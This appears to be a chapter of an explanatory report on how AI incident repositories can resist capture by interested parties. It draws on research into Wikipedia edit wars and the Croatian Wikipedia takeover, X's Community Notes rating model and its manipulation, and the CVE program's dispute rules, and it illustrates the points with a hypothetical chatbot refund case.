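None of these audits compared admitted and rejected submissions company by company, so they do not show whether moderators have favored anyone.

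## Disputes and takeover: evidence from Wikipedia

Researchers know far more about disputes on Wikipedia than about disputes in AI incident databases, because Wikipedia publishes every edit and discussion post. Its volunteers include people with strong political views and a few with commercial motives. Their edits show how interested people fight over an entry and what can happen when some of them become moderators.

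### Edit wars, disagreements and takeovers

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or revert an edit by restoring an earlier version. In an edit war, editors keep reverting one another instead of settling what the article should say. In a lasting disagreement, editors still hold opposing views but argue under rules that neither side controls. Wikipedia's moderators, called administrators, can lock articles and block users. In a takeover, one group controls these moderator roles and decides disputes in its own favor.

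Suppose the repository in the refund case let people edit its entries as freely as Wikipedia does:

| | What happens to the entry | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Edit war | Two people keep changing "Invented Refund Rule" to "Gave Inaccurate Refund Information" and back | They compromise, get tired or someone steps in |
| Lasting disagreement | They still dislike each other's title but leave a compromise in place and argue on the discussion page | It may never end, and does little harm |
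| Takeover | The developer's employees hold the moderator roles, choose the milder title and block whoever objects | Someone outside the group has to intervene |

The people involved can find it hard to tell a dispute from a takeover. Someone who loses every argument may be facing a takeover or may simply be wrong. If four of five moderators prefer "Invented" and overrule the fifth, they have made an ordinary decision. It starts to look like a takeover if they then block the fifth for objecting, or appoint only people who agree with them.

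One person's dominance also isn't enough to show a takeover. Atherton has written most of the AI Incident Database's entries, but nothing suggests that he became the main contributor by shutting out people who disagreed.

A takeover can be harder to notice than an edit war. Once a group has blocked its opponents, nobody is left to revert its changes, and the entry looks as settled as one that everyone accepts. Measures of conflict can therefore miss the most successful takeovers.

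### Measuring controversy

Software can find reverts by checking whether a new version of an article is identical to an earlier one. Many reverts only remove vandalism, however, so counting them all would exaggerate the amount of disagreement. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, counted only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other. They gave more weight to fights between editors who had both worked on the article a lot, since vandals rarely last that long. Their measure of controversy is:

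M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made. The formula adds up the smaller of these two numbers for each mutual revert, leaving out the pair with the highest value. E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts.

Suppose four editors have made 200, 120, 50 and 3 edits to an article. The most active one has fought each of the others, and the second and third have also fought each other. Counting each fight once, the pairs score 120, 50, 3 and 50. Without the 120, the scores add up to 103, and multiplying by four editors gives M = 412. If a fifth editor with 100 edits starts fighting the two most active ones, the sum rises to 303 and M to 1,515. If the fifth editor were instead a vandal with three edits, M would rise only to 545.

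Yasseri and colleagues treated articles scoring above 1,000 as controversial, a threshold they chose by comparing the scores with human judgments. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014), a later paper using the same measure, cites an independent study that found it among the most reliable for identifying very controversial articles. *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) proposes a rival measure, also based on mutual reverts, and argues that it separates conflict from collaboration better than earlier ones, though neither measure shows which side of a dispute was right.

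### How edit wars end and start again

Serious edit wars are rare. Of the 3.2 million articles on English Wikipedia in January 2010, about 12,000 (less than half of one percent) scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

M almost never falls, because it adds up all the fighting in an article's history. To see whether a war had ended, Yasseri and colleagues checked whether M had stopped rising as people continued to edit. They found three patterns. In some articles, such as the one on the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten's Muhammad cartoons, the fighting grew quickly and then died down as editors reached a consensus. In others, such as the one on Iran, fighting alternated with calm. A third group, which included the articles on anarchism and Barack Obama, never settled, even briefly. Most controversial articles followed the first or third pattern.

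Edit wars can restart because of news or because new editors dislike a compromise they didn't help make. In 44 articles about settled facts, where news should matter little, edit wars were an average of about 1,300 edits apart. Entries in an AI repository are more exposed to news. A title that everyone has accepted may become controversial again when a court rules on the case or the company releases its own investigation.

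Much of the fighting on Wikipedia involves very few editors. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the article's conflict score. But in the endless edit wars, new editors kept replacing those who left.

Yasseri and colleagues also read discussion pages and concluded that debates rarely end on their merits, but usually because someone intervenes, everyone is exhausted or one side clearly has more people. This is an impression from reading, so it is weaker evidence than the counts. If it is right, a company has an advantage in any long argument with volunteers, because it can pay someone to keep arguing.

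A repository could look for changes in editing in the weeks around a product launch or a lawsuit. *Editorial governance under pressure* (2026) looked for such changes on US politicians' Wikipedia pages during the 2024 election. The study used software to predict which edits other people would revert and to find when editing patterns changed. It also classified more than 1,700 edits by hand.

### Who reverts whom, and who wins

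Some reverts seem to have more to do with the other editor than with the text. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics of Disagreement*, analyzed about 4.7 million reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia. They compared what followed each revert within 24 hours with what followed in versions of the data where they had shuffled the times of each editor's reverts.

Three responses to a revert were more common than in the shuffled data: the first editor reverted the same person again, the reverted editor retaliated, or a third editor reverted the first. People mostly retaliated against editors about as experienced as themselves, and up to half of the time they did so in a different article, which is hard to explain as defending their own text.

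The third editors usually had less experience than either of the other two. Tsvetkova (2016), in *New Paper*, suggests that they were trying to make friends. The study also mentions the possibility that some were sockpuppets, extra accounts that an editor runs while pretending to be someone else.

Tsvetkova and colleagues found no evidence that editors coordinated to revert one person. This is mildly reassuring, but they excluded anonymous accounts, and a coordinated group can easily spread its reverts over more than a day. They also excluded anyone whose edits had all been reverted, treating them as vandals. That is reasonable for most articles, but if a group had taken over an article and rejected everything a newcomer wrote, the newcomer would have been left out of the data.

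The more biased camp can win an edit war. *The colonization of Wikipedia* (Morris-O'Connor, Strotmann and Zhao, 2022) compared opposing camps in many areas of English Wikipedia. Camps that won outright showed much more biasing editing behavior than the camps they defeated. Biased editors may win because they care more, or editors may become less careful about neutrality once nobody can stop them.

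The same study also looks closely at an edit war between two senior editors and concludes that the winner silenced traditional medical knowledge. Someone who thinks an encyclopedia should hold medical claims to a high standard of evidence might defend the same edits. The comparison of many camps is therefore more useful here than this single case.

### When opposing sides write together

Disagreement can improve an article if the sides are balanced. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much the editor had written in articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They used the spread of these scores to measure how politically mixed each article's editors were, and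 an algorithm to rate the article on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale.

Politically mixed groups produced higher-rated articles, even after the researchers adjusted for length and the numbers of edits and editors. A one-unit increase in the variance of editors' political scores multiplied the odds of a higher rating by almost 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other subjects. But the variance on this scale can't exceed 1, and it was only 0.04 across all editors of political articles. If the model holds for small changes, raising the variance by 0.04 would multiply the odds for political articles by only about 1.12.

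The measures are also rough. Editors' estimated politics correlated at only 0.35 with how 28 American respondents described their own politics, and the algorithm picked exactly the right quality level 63 percent of the time. It rated articles by features of their content, so a well-organized article could be misleading and still rate well. Editors also chose which articles to work on, so people who willingly work with opponents may simply be better editors.

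The discussion pages suggest how mixed groups might help. Editors in these groups argued more and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, but were less hostile. According to the survey, when lone editors tried to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained, the conflict was more bitter and often ended in bans.

Shi and colleagues suggest that a project like Wikipedia may need some biased contributors, since neutral people often have better things to do than argue about a contested article. This is another reason not to restrict an AI repository to disinterested moderators. An employee of the developer and a consumer advocate might together write a better entry on the refund case than two people who don't care about it. But the employee, unlike political opponents on Wikipedia, might lose their job for changing their mind, so the employee and the advocate may compromise less easily.

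### Administrators before and after election

A group that keeps losing arguments can try to get its members elected as administrators. In 2008 Harper's Magazine covered leaked messages from the advocacy group CAMERA that described such a plan. Members would edit Wikipedia inoffensively until other editors elected them, then use their position to influence disputes about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Candidates face a week of public scrutiny and in practice need about 69 percent support. Once elected, they get little oversight unless they blatantly break the rules.

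The leak prompted the broader question of how many administrators had changed their behavior after winning an election. *Manipulation Among the Arbiters of Collective Intelligence* (Das, Lavoie and Magdon-Ismail, 2013) examines this question, and a longer version adds further tests.

Administrators have good reason to work on controversial articles, because they settle disputes. The researchers therefore looked for those who began to concentrate on one controversial topic. Their Clustered Controversy score, or CC-Score, works as follows:

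1. A model gives each article a controversy value, c, between 0 and 1. It uses features such as the number of reverts and of different editors.
2. For each article, p is the share of an editor's edits that went to it. The article's impact is c × p.
3. Another model compares the topics of the articles the editor worked on and measures how similar each pair is.
4. Each article gets a clustering value. This is high if the editor's other articles that resemble it also resemble one another, with more weight on those that are controversial and that the editor edits often.
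5. The CC-Score is the sum, over all the editor's articles, of impact × clustering.

Suppose an editor makes 40 percent of their edits to an article on homeopathy with a controversy value of 0.5. The article's impact is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. It adds 0.18 to the editor's score if they mostly work on similar articles and the clustering value is 0.9, but only 0.02 if their other work is scattered and the clustering value is 0.1.

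Das and colleagues calculated the score for the 180 days before and after election, using the history of English Wikipedia up to February 2012. The sample included about 1,350 successful candidates. For comparison, they measured how much the score changed over time for editors who had never stood for election, and found the amount of change that only 5 percent exceeded. By chance, about 67.5 of the new administrators should have exceeded that amount, but 119 did, or almost 9 percent.

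One of the administrators had edited mostly about search engine optimization and similar subjects before the election. Afterward, homeopathy made up 74 percent of this administrator's CC-Score and waterboarding another 22 percent. Another administrator's interests had ranged from Boolean algebra to the Beatles, but after the election the article on abortion made up 84 percent of that administrator's score.

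Of the 119 administrators who exceeded the level, about 67 would have done so anyway. The excess of about 51 is nearly 4 percent of the sample and far more than chance would produce, but nobody can tell which of the 119 belong to it.

Candidates who lost with similar support did not show the same increase. This suggests that becoming an administrator changed people's behavior, but it doesn't show that they had planned the change. Someone with a hidden agenda would have little reason to reveal it after losing. But the same pattern could appear among honest candidates, because a winner might be asked to calm a dispute about abortion and stay to look after the article, while a loser would carry on as before. Das and colleagues acknowledge that some of the administrators may have acted in good faith, but argue that the change still matters because one administrator's unconscious bias can come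 to dominate an article.

### How well the score detects bias

Das and colleagues tested whether the score identifies people who push a point of view. They compared 2,249 active editors whom Wikipedia had blocked for offenses such as edit warring and using sockpuppets with editors it had never blocked. A randomly chosen blocked editor scored higher than a randomly chosen never-blocked editor 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. But a simpler score that ignored clustering reached 67 percent, so measuring how much editors concentrated on one topic added almost nothing.

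Das and colleagues also searched for phrases that one US party's politicians use much more than the other's. High-scoring administrators added such phrases in 54 of 14,145 edits, compared with 29 of 14,094 for low-scoring ones. They take this as evidence of manipulation. However, the edits came from all subjects, and high-scoring administrators worked more on politics, so they had more occasions to use political phrases. A comparison within political articles would be more convincing.

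The main result held under several changes to the method. With a different weighting of the signs of controversy, 146 administrators exceeded the level instead of 119. The result disappeared under one transformation, which gave many more articles a high controversy value. Das and colleagues reply that this transformation hides the change they were looking for, from moderately controversial subjects to the most controversial ones. That is plausible, but the result then depends on how one defines controversy.

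The share of votes a candidate received did not predict whose CC-Score would increase. A score that gave more weight to voters whose judgments tended to match election results predicted this better. On average, CC-Score did not increase significantly among the 642 administrators with the highest weighted scores, but it did among the other 708. A repository that elects its moderators should therefore consider who supports a candidate as well as how many do, especially if an organization can recruit voters.

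### An administrator with a commercial interest

An editor called Wifione joined Wikipedia in 2009 and at first worked heavily on articles about the Indian Institute of Planning and Management, an unaccredited business school. Wifione then edited them much less and won election as an administrator. About eight months later, Wifione resumed editing articles about the school and its competitors. In February 2015 the Arbitration Committee, a panel that handles serious disputes on English Wikipedia, banned Wifione over allegations of promoting the school and denigrating its rivals for commercial reasons.

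Das and colleagues present the case as an example of what the CC-Score can reveal over a long period. But their main comparison stopped 180 days after the election, about two months before Wifione returned to the subject, so it would miss an administrator who waited that long.

A repository could check for this more simply by recording the share of each moderator's decisions that concern each company, then measuring it again a year or two after appointment. A moderator who suddenly spends half their time on one developer may have a good reason, such as a wave of lawsuits, so colleagues could ask before assuming anything worse.

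Wifione's case is closer to the problem of AI records than most political edit wars are, because it involved a business and its competitors. As in the refund case, the edits alone can't show whether an interest motivated them.

### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia chooses its own administrators and writes many of its own rules. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that the group introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and that it reverted the edits of editors who disagreed, or blocked or banned them.

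The article on Jasenovac shows what this did to the record. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedia called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the much lower death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates. Readers could discover the problem by comparing language editions, but many had no reason to.

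*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, dates editors' first complaints to about 2007 and news coverage to 2010. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that the group's leader, an administrator called Kubura, manipulated discussions and elections with sockpuppets, extra accounts posing as different people. It also reports that other editors tried several times to regain control and failed.

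They could also appeal to editors of other Wikimedia projects through public discussions on a shared site, Meta. Appeals there failed for years, until one discussion ended in a global ban on Kubura in November 2020. Other administrators also lost their positions. Kharazian and colleagues attribute this largely to volunteers.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, then hired an outside expert to assess what had happened, and published the report in June 2021 without naming the expert. The report confirmed the disinformation and called the failure of the Meta process a significant weakness in how Wikimedia governs itself. It recommended rebuilding Croatian Wikipedia's local governance, choosing administrators jointly with the editions in closely related languages, and considering a merger with the Serbo-Croatian edition, from which the Croatian one had split. It also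 warned that the banned administrators could return under new names.

Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks. In a comment below the article, Smallbones gave the volunteers all the credit for ending the takeover after ten years of trying "with little help from the WMF". Smallbones thought the report might help end the next one in three or four years.

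### Why it happened there

The Foundation's report attributed the takeover partly to splitting one mutually intelligible language across several Wikipedias. Editors could sort themselves by political opinion, so each edition lost some of the people who would have objected. Kharazian and colleagues point out that the Serbian and Bosnian editions also split off, but seemed to avoid a takeover.

Researchers who compared the Croatian and Serbian editions through interviews proposed that three conditions together made a takeover possible: people saw the project as a valuable target, its early leaders were slow to let others into positions of authority, and it relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. Having few editors was not enough to cause a takeover. The Bosnian edition had averaged only 44 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition and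 318 for the Serbian one.

The comparison with Serbian Wikipedia has become less clear. The Record noted that the Foundation's report had already pointed to possibly similar far-right editing there. In 2026 the Foundation banned a group of Serbian Wikipedia editors, whom many news outlets described as ultranationalists. The Signpost (2026) found at first glance that the group included supporters and opponents of the Serbian government, and people who had rarely edited political articles, but it lacked the resources to investigate further. The bans make it harder to treat the Serbian edition as the healthy one in the comparison, though they don't prove that anyone had taken it over.

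A case study of two projects also can't show that all three conditions are necessary. The researchers knew which project had failed when they looked for differences. Their explanation would be stronger if it correctly predicted which other projects run into trouble.

### How far this applies to AI repositories

The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, which summarizes the Croatian study, suggests that other self-governing online communities may face similar threats. Most of the differences between an AI repository and Wikipedia make a takeover easier.

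An interested party would have fewer people to win over at the AI Incident Database than on Wikipedia. Kubura's group had to outvote or block dozens of active editors. At the database, an interested party would need to influence only one or both of the two incident editors, perhaps by hiring them, and wouldn't need sockpuppets or an election. A database run by a small team of honest people can be safe for years, but it has little protection if one of them changes jobs.

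Disputes leave fewer traces in the AI Incident Database than on Wikipedia. The public can submit reports but can't revert the database's editors, so a submitter's disagreement with a decision never becomes an edit war that outsiders could find. Even if the two editors kept reverting each other, Yasseri and colleagues' formula would give the entry a score of zero, because it excludes the highest-valued pair of editors and there would be no other pair. A repository this small should instead count rejected submissions, correction requests and changes to an entry's title or tags, and check whether they cluster around one company.

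**Interested parties in AI records have more money and narrower goals than the Croatian Wikipedia administrators did.** The administrators wanted to change how people saw a whole period of history, which required them to control hundreds of articles. A developer might care about only a few entries, such as one about a death that its lawyers are contesting. Getting a moderator to delay those entries would take less effort than taking over the database and would be harder to notice. However, if a repository repeatedly favors one company, people can more easily identify who benefits.

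**Often nobody has authority over the moderators.** Croatian editors could appeal to other Wikimedia projects and eventually to the Foundation, yet resolving the problem still took about a decade. A small repository may have only a board, whose members may work in the same industry or have appointed the moderators. The Croatian case suggests that an appeals body is of little use unless it can investigate and remove people. It should also exist before the first serious dispute, because a group that already controls the repository has no reason to create one.

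Kharazian and colleagues' conditions help identify when a repository is at risk of takeover. A database becomes a more attractive target as regulators, insurers and journalists rely on it. It becomes more vulnerable if the same few people choose all new moderators, or if it has detailed rules for writing entries but none for removing moderators.

Most entries in AI repositories rest on published reports, so an outsider can check an entry against its sources or another repository's account of the same event, much as readers could compare the Croatian Wikipedia article on Jasenovac with the English one. This can reveal a biased title or a missing tag, but it doesn't help with a rejected forum post if nobody else kept a copy.

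Dissatisfied people can also leave. Because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC publish their data, critics could copy it and start a rival collection. The threat of losing contributors might discourage a takeover, but an actual split would remove a reason for opponents to cooperate. Shi and colleagues argue that Wikipedia's dominance forces political opponents to work together, since each subject has only one article and most readers will look there. If companies and campaigners each kept their own record of AI failures, they would no longer have to agree on a single entry. Each collection could then become one-sided, a risk the Foundation's report describes in the separation of the Wikipedia editions.

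## Fair procedure when every reviewer has a stake

Companies and campaigners can share one record only if they settle disagreements through a process that neither side controls. Few people are both qualified to moderate and free of any stake, but a repository can arrange the work to reduce how much each moderator's stake affects the result.

### Impartial people and impartial procedures

An impartial person judges a case the same way no matter who benefits, but a procedure can be impartial even when the people using it are not. It must give no participant a way to tilt the result toward their own side. Two children who both want the bigger piece of cake can divide it fairly if one cuts and the other chooses. A judge with no stake in a case can still run an unfair hearing by listening to only one side.

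The cake procedure works because the children want opposite things, both can see the pieces, and a parent makes them stick to the rule. Moderators of AI records can't count on any of these conditions. An employee of the developer and a consumer advocate would watch each other closely in the refund case, but two consultants who sell advice on AI risk both gain if AI looks dangerous, so neither has a reason to object when the other accepts a weak report. Nobody can see directly whether the customer relied on the chatbot's answer. And in a small repository, the people who must follow the rules also enforce them.

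A good procedure has to bring out the evidence as well as be impartial, because impartiality alone doesn't make a record accurate. For example, a moderator who decided every submission by coin toss would favor nobody but produce a useless record.

A procedure can therefore substitute for an impartial person when the stakes concern a particular company and someone on the other side can object, but it does little about an interest that everyone involved shares.

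### Who decides

Suppose the customer in the refund case has now sent a receipt, time-stamped ten minutes after the chatbot's answer. One of the three moderators works for the chatbot's developer, another for a rival developer, and the third for a consumer group that wants stricter rules for chatbots.

Recusal prevents the most obvious abuse, in which the employee rejects the report to protect their employer. The repository loses its best-informed reviewer, although the employee can still submit evidence, such as how the chatbot stores its transcripts, as long as they don't vote. But the two remaining moderators both gain from an entry that embarrasses the developer. If the rival steps aside too, as they should, the campaigner decides alone. Recusal also depends on people declaring their interests, and a company could exploit it by offering consulting work to a moderator it wants off its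 cases.

A small repository could fill the gap by borrowing a reviewer from another repository. Suppose it finds an engineer who builds chatbots for hospitals and has no tie to the developer, the shop or the rival. The engineer probably sympathizes with people who build chatbots, and the campaigner with people who complain about them. Recusal cannot remove these general sympathies, but requiring both to approve the entry guards against them.

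Dual approval has a cost that depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the campaigner wrongly admits 20 percent of weak reports and wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound ones, while the engineer does the reverse. If they make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Weak reports admitted | Sound reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 1% | 24% |
| Either can approve | 24% | 1% |

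If two reviewers with different interests must both approve a report, either can block it, and every deadlock favors the company. The repository should decide in advance how to handle disputed reports, for instance by giving them to a third reviewer. Requiring both approvals also fails when the reviewers trade favors, or when their interests differ on paper but not in practice.

Random assignment stops moderators from picking the cases they care about and submitters from waiting until a friendly moderator is on duty. It sometimes gives a medical case to someone who knows only cars. It also can't correct a lopsided pool. If eight of ten moderators are campaigners, a random draw of two will pick two campaigners 62 percent of the time, so it is better to draw one person from each side. In the refund case, only the campaigner is eligible, so there is no one else to draw. But the borrowed reviewer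 should be drawn by lot from a list, so that the campaigner can't choose a friend.

Fixed terms make it harder for one group to hold the moderator roles indefinitely. They also prompt regular reviews of how moderators have used the role, which is useful because some Wikipedia administrators changed what they worked on after their election. But strict limits remove experienced people. At the AI Incident Database, one would eventually remove the editor who has added more than half of the incidents. Fixed terms also fail if the same few people keep reappointing each other, and a moderator whose term is ending may be looking for a job at one of the companies in the record. Fairly long, nonrenewable terms that end in different years reduce some of these problems. With such terms, the developer would have to influence two of the three appointments, in different years, to control the refund repository.

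### What the losing side can do

A right of reply lets a company answer an entry in its own words without giving it control over the entry. In the refund case, the developer and the shop could each have 150 words under the entry, dated and signed by a named person. The moderators wouldn't edit the replies, and a missing reply wouldn't delay publication. This prevents a one-sided record and gives companies an alternative to pressuring a moderator.

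Someone has to check each reply for private information, such as the customer's order history. Some companies will use their replies to advertise. Others will stay silent because their lawyers fear a reply could become evidence, so readers shouldn't take silence as an admission. The customer needs the same right to reply, or the company will always have the last word. If a reply proves the entry is wrong, the moderators should correct the entry instead of leaving the error in place above the reply.

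Moderators who are outvoted can publish a dissent. Suppose the campaigner wants the title to say "Invented Refund Rule", the engineer prefers "Gave Inaccurate Refund Information", and a third reviewer sides with the engineer. The campaigner could add two sentences to the entry's history saying that no version of the shop's policy contained the rule. Dissent prevents an entry from looking more settled than it is and shows outsiders what to check. It can also expose volunteers to harassment or annoy their employers, so some moderators will keep quiet. If moderators dissent from everything, readers will stop paying attention to dissents.

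An appeal to an outside body keeps moderators from being the final judges of their own work. Appeals take time and usually money, and companies will use them more than customers because they have lawyers. A free appeal with a one-page form would reduce that advantage. Customers must also be able to appeal a rejection, or the appeals body will hear only from people who want less in the record. Appeals fail when the moderators choose the judges or can ignore them. The editors who lost control of Croatian Wikipedia spent years appealing to a process that didn't work. In the refund case, the body could overturn the milder title if the moderators had ignored evidence, but should let it stand if both titles were defensible.

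### How X rates notes by agreement between camps

Dual approval requires someone to know which interests the reviewers have. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, infers the sides from how people vote. Contributors write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the original model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

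predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

- μ is the general mean, which reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall.
- The rater term, i(rater), is higher for generous raters and lower for harsh ones.
- The note term, i(note), is the helpfulness that the rest of the formula can't explain.
- The viewpoint scores, f(rater) and f(note), place people and notes on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the two sides of zero "camps". The product is positive when a rater and a note are in the same camp, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are in opposite camps.

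The model is given no labels for who is on the left or the right. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, subject to a penalty that keeps them small. The penalty on the note term is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint scores, so the model mostly attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint where it can. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note must have a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks.

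In a simplified example, the general mean is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and raters have a viewpoint score of 0.5 in camp A and −0.5 in camp B. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.8 for each "helpful" rating and −0.2 for each "not helpful" rating. If the camps supply equal numbers of ratings, the note term is the sum of these remainders divided by about nine more than the number of ratings. Laprevotte describes the extra nine as ghost ratings, which hold down the score of any note that few people have rated.

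If ten people in camp A like a note and ten in camp B don't, the remainders add up to 8 − 2 = 6, and the note term is 6 / 29, or 0.21. If all twenty like it, the note term is 16 / 29, or 0.55.

| Helpful ratings out of 20 | Note term | Note's viewpoint score | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 from A, 0 of 10 from B | 0.21 | 0.74 | No |
| 20 of 20 from A, nobody from B | 0.30 | 0.74 | No |
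| 10 of 10 from A, 6 of 10 from B | 0.41 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 from A, 10 of 10 from B | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |

A note with twenty helpful ratings fails if they all come from camp A, although a majority vote would have published it. Even a thousand unanimous ratings from camp A would raise the note term to only 0.35. A note with sixteen helpful ratings passes if six of them come from camp B.

The example treats the mean and the raters' scores as known, whereas X estimates all the values together and recalculates them every hour. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains the real model in the same way, describing the note term as roughly an average of the ratings after removing each rater's generosity and viewpoint.

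### Accuracy, delay and manipulation

The notes X publishes seem fairly accurate, at least on subjects where people can look up the answer. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

The larger problem is that X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a note added within 12 hours roughly halves a post's further sharing, while one added after about 48 hours reduces it by less than 10 percent. Many unpublished notes lack raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other check in his reconstruction of the model and found that a third would reach the threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 69 percent of the older notes in this group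 got no further ratings from eligible raters after three days.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters, so they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater rated every note and opinion wasn't polarized, the system withheld only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. With as few ratings per note as on X, it withheld more than 40 percent under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80 percent of those published were unhelpful. These numbers depend on how the researchers modeled people, so they are better evidence of where the method is weak than of how often X makes these errors.

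In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between 2022 and 2024 and found that 30.2 percent later lost their helpful status. After a note appeared, ratings became more favorable among people who usually agreed with its author and less favorable among those who usually disagreed. Some of those notes may have deserved to disappear, but the pattern suggests that visibility attracts partisans. Publishing an entry about a well-known company would probably attract them too.

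Organized groups can influence the results too. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep chosen helpful notes from appearing. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have lifted as many as 10.7 percent of lower-scoring notes over the threshold in the core model. Four of the seven authors disclose that they work on Community Notes for X, an interest that would more naturally have led them to find less vulnerability to manipulation. X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it asked contributors for, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. It also requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each camp. These are versions of random assignment and dual approval for a very large group. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes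 about 6 percent of proposed notes. According to Laprevotte, it considers the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend its pilot to more countries.

### Agreement is not truth

The method measures whether a note persuades both sides, which is good evidence of accuracy only if people on each side are willing to admit facts that hurt them. Both sides can agree on something false, and one side can reject something true because it is embarrassing.

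Rewarding agreement can also change what people say. In September 2022, X began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final result. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers interpret this as minority raters conforming to the majority. It could also mean that people became less partisan, as X would have wanted. Newcomers shifted less than people who were there when the rule changed, which gives the researchers' explanation some support. Either way, a repository shouldn't judge its moderators by how often they agree with the final decision, because that would punish the dissent it asks them to publish.

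The refund repository couldn't use the X model because its three moderators produce too few ratings to estimate anyone's viewpoint. Even a large repository would have trouble placing its moderators on a single spectrum of viewpoints, because employees of two rival developers might agree about regulation but disagree about every entry that names either company.

The idea behind the model is still useful for choosing words. If the engineer and the campaigner both accept "Gave a Customer a Refund Rule That Did Not Exist", that title is probably fairer than one either would have written alone. But reviewers should use the receipt to determine whether the customer bought the goods after reading the answer. If the receipt is genuine, the developer's refusal to accept it shouldn't keep the purchase out of the entry.

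### When vendors record their own flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program does almost the opposite of recusal. It gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The program authorizes other organizations to assign these numbers, including many vendors that number flaws in their own products.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the vendor the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root must have someone else assign the number within another 72 hours. If the flaw isn't public yet and the vendor denies that it exists, the person who reported it must open a dispute.

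Several rules limit the vendor's discretion:

- An assigner that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number.
- An assigner that withdraws a published record must explain why.
- A record marked "disputed" must include an explanation, and program members must show both when they display the record.
- The program's board can revoke an assigner's status after serious or repeated violations.

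Anyone can dispute a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's original policy (2022), revised in July 2025, a dispute started with the assigner and could go up to its Root, then a Top-Level Root, and finally a Council of Roots, which could decline to hear it. If the dispute was valid but the assigner refused to change the record, another body tagged it "disputed" and added the reasons.

Critics object that a vendor can decide an embarrassing flaw doesn't count. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assign CVE numbers for their own software. Feedbagel's *Inside a CVE dispute* quotes their blog as saying "it is we who decides", followed by "No more bogus CVEs". Curl's lead developer, who posts as bagder, later described a dispute in which a reporter wanted a number and the project didn't. Reporters can be interested parties too, since some of them want the credit for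 finding a flaw. But the vendor decides first, and a reporter who disagrees has to appeal.

In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) discussed a case in which this system worked, though slowly. A vendor didn't consider a reported problem a vulnerability. Another assigner disputed this on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. According to the minutes, the 72-hour expectation for assigning a number starts only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so a vendor can delay the deadline by taking a long time to decide. Board members complained that disputes are hard to track because they run through email threads across several organizations.

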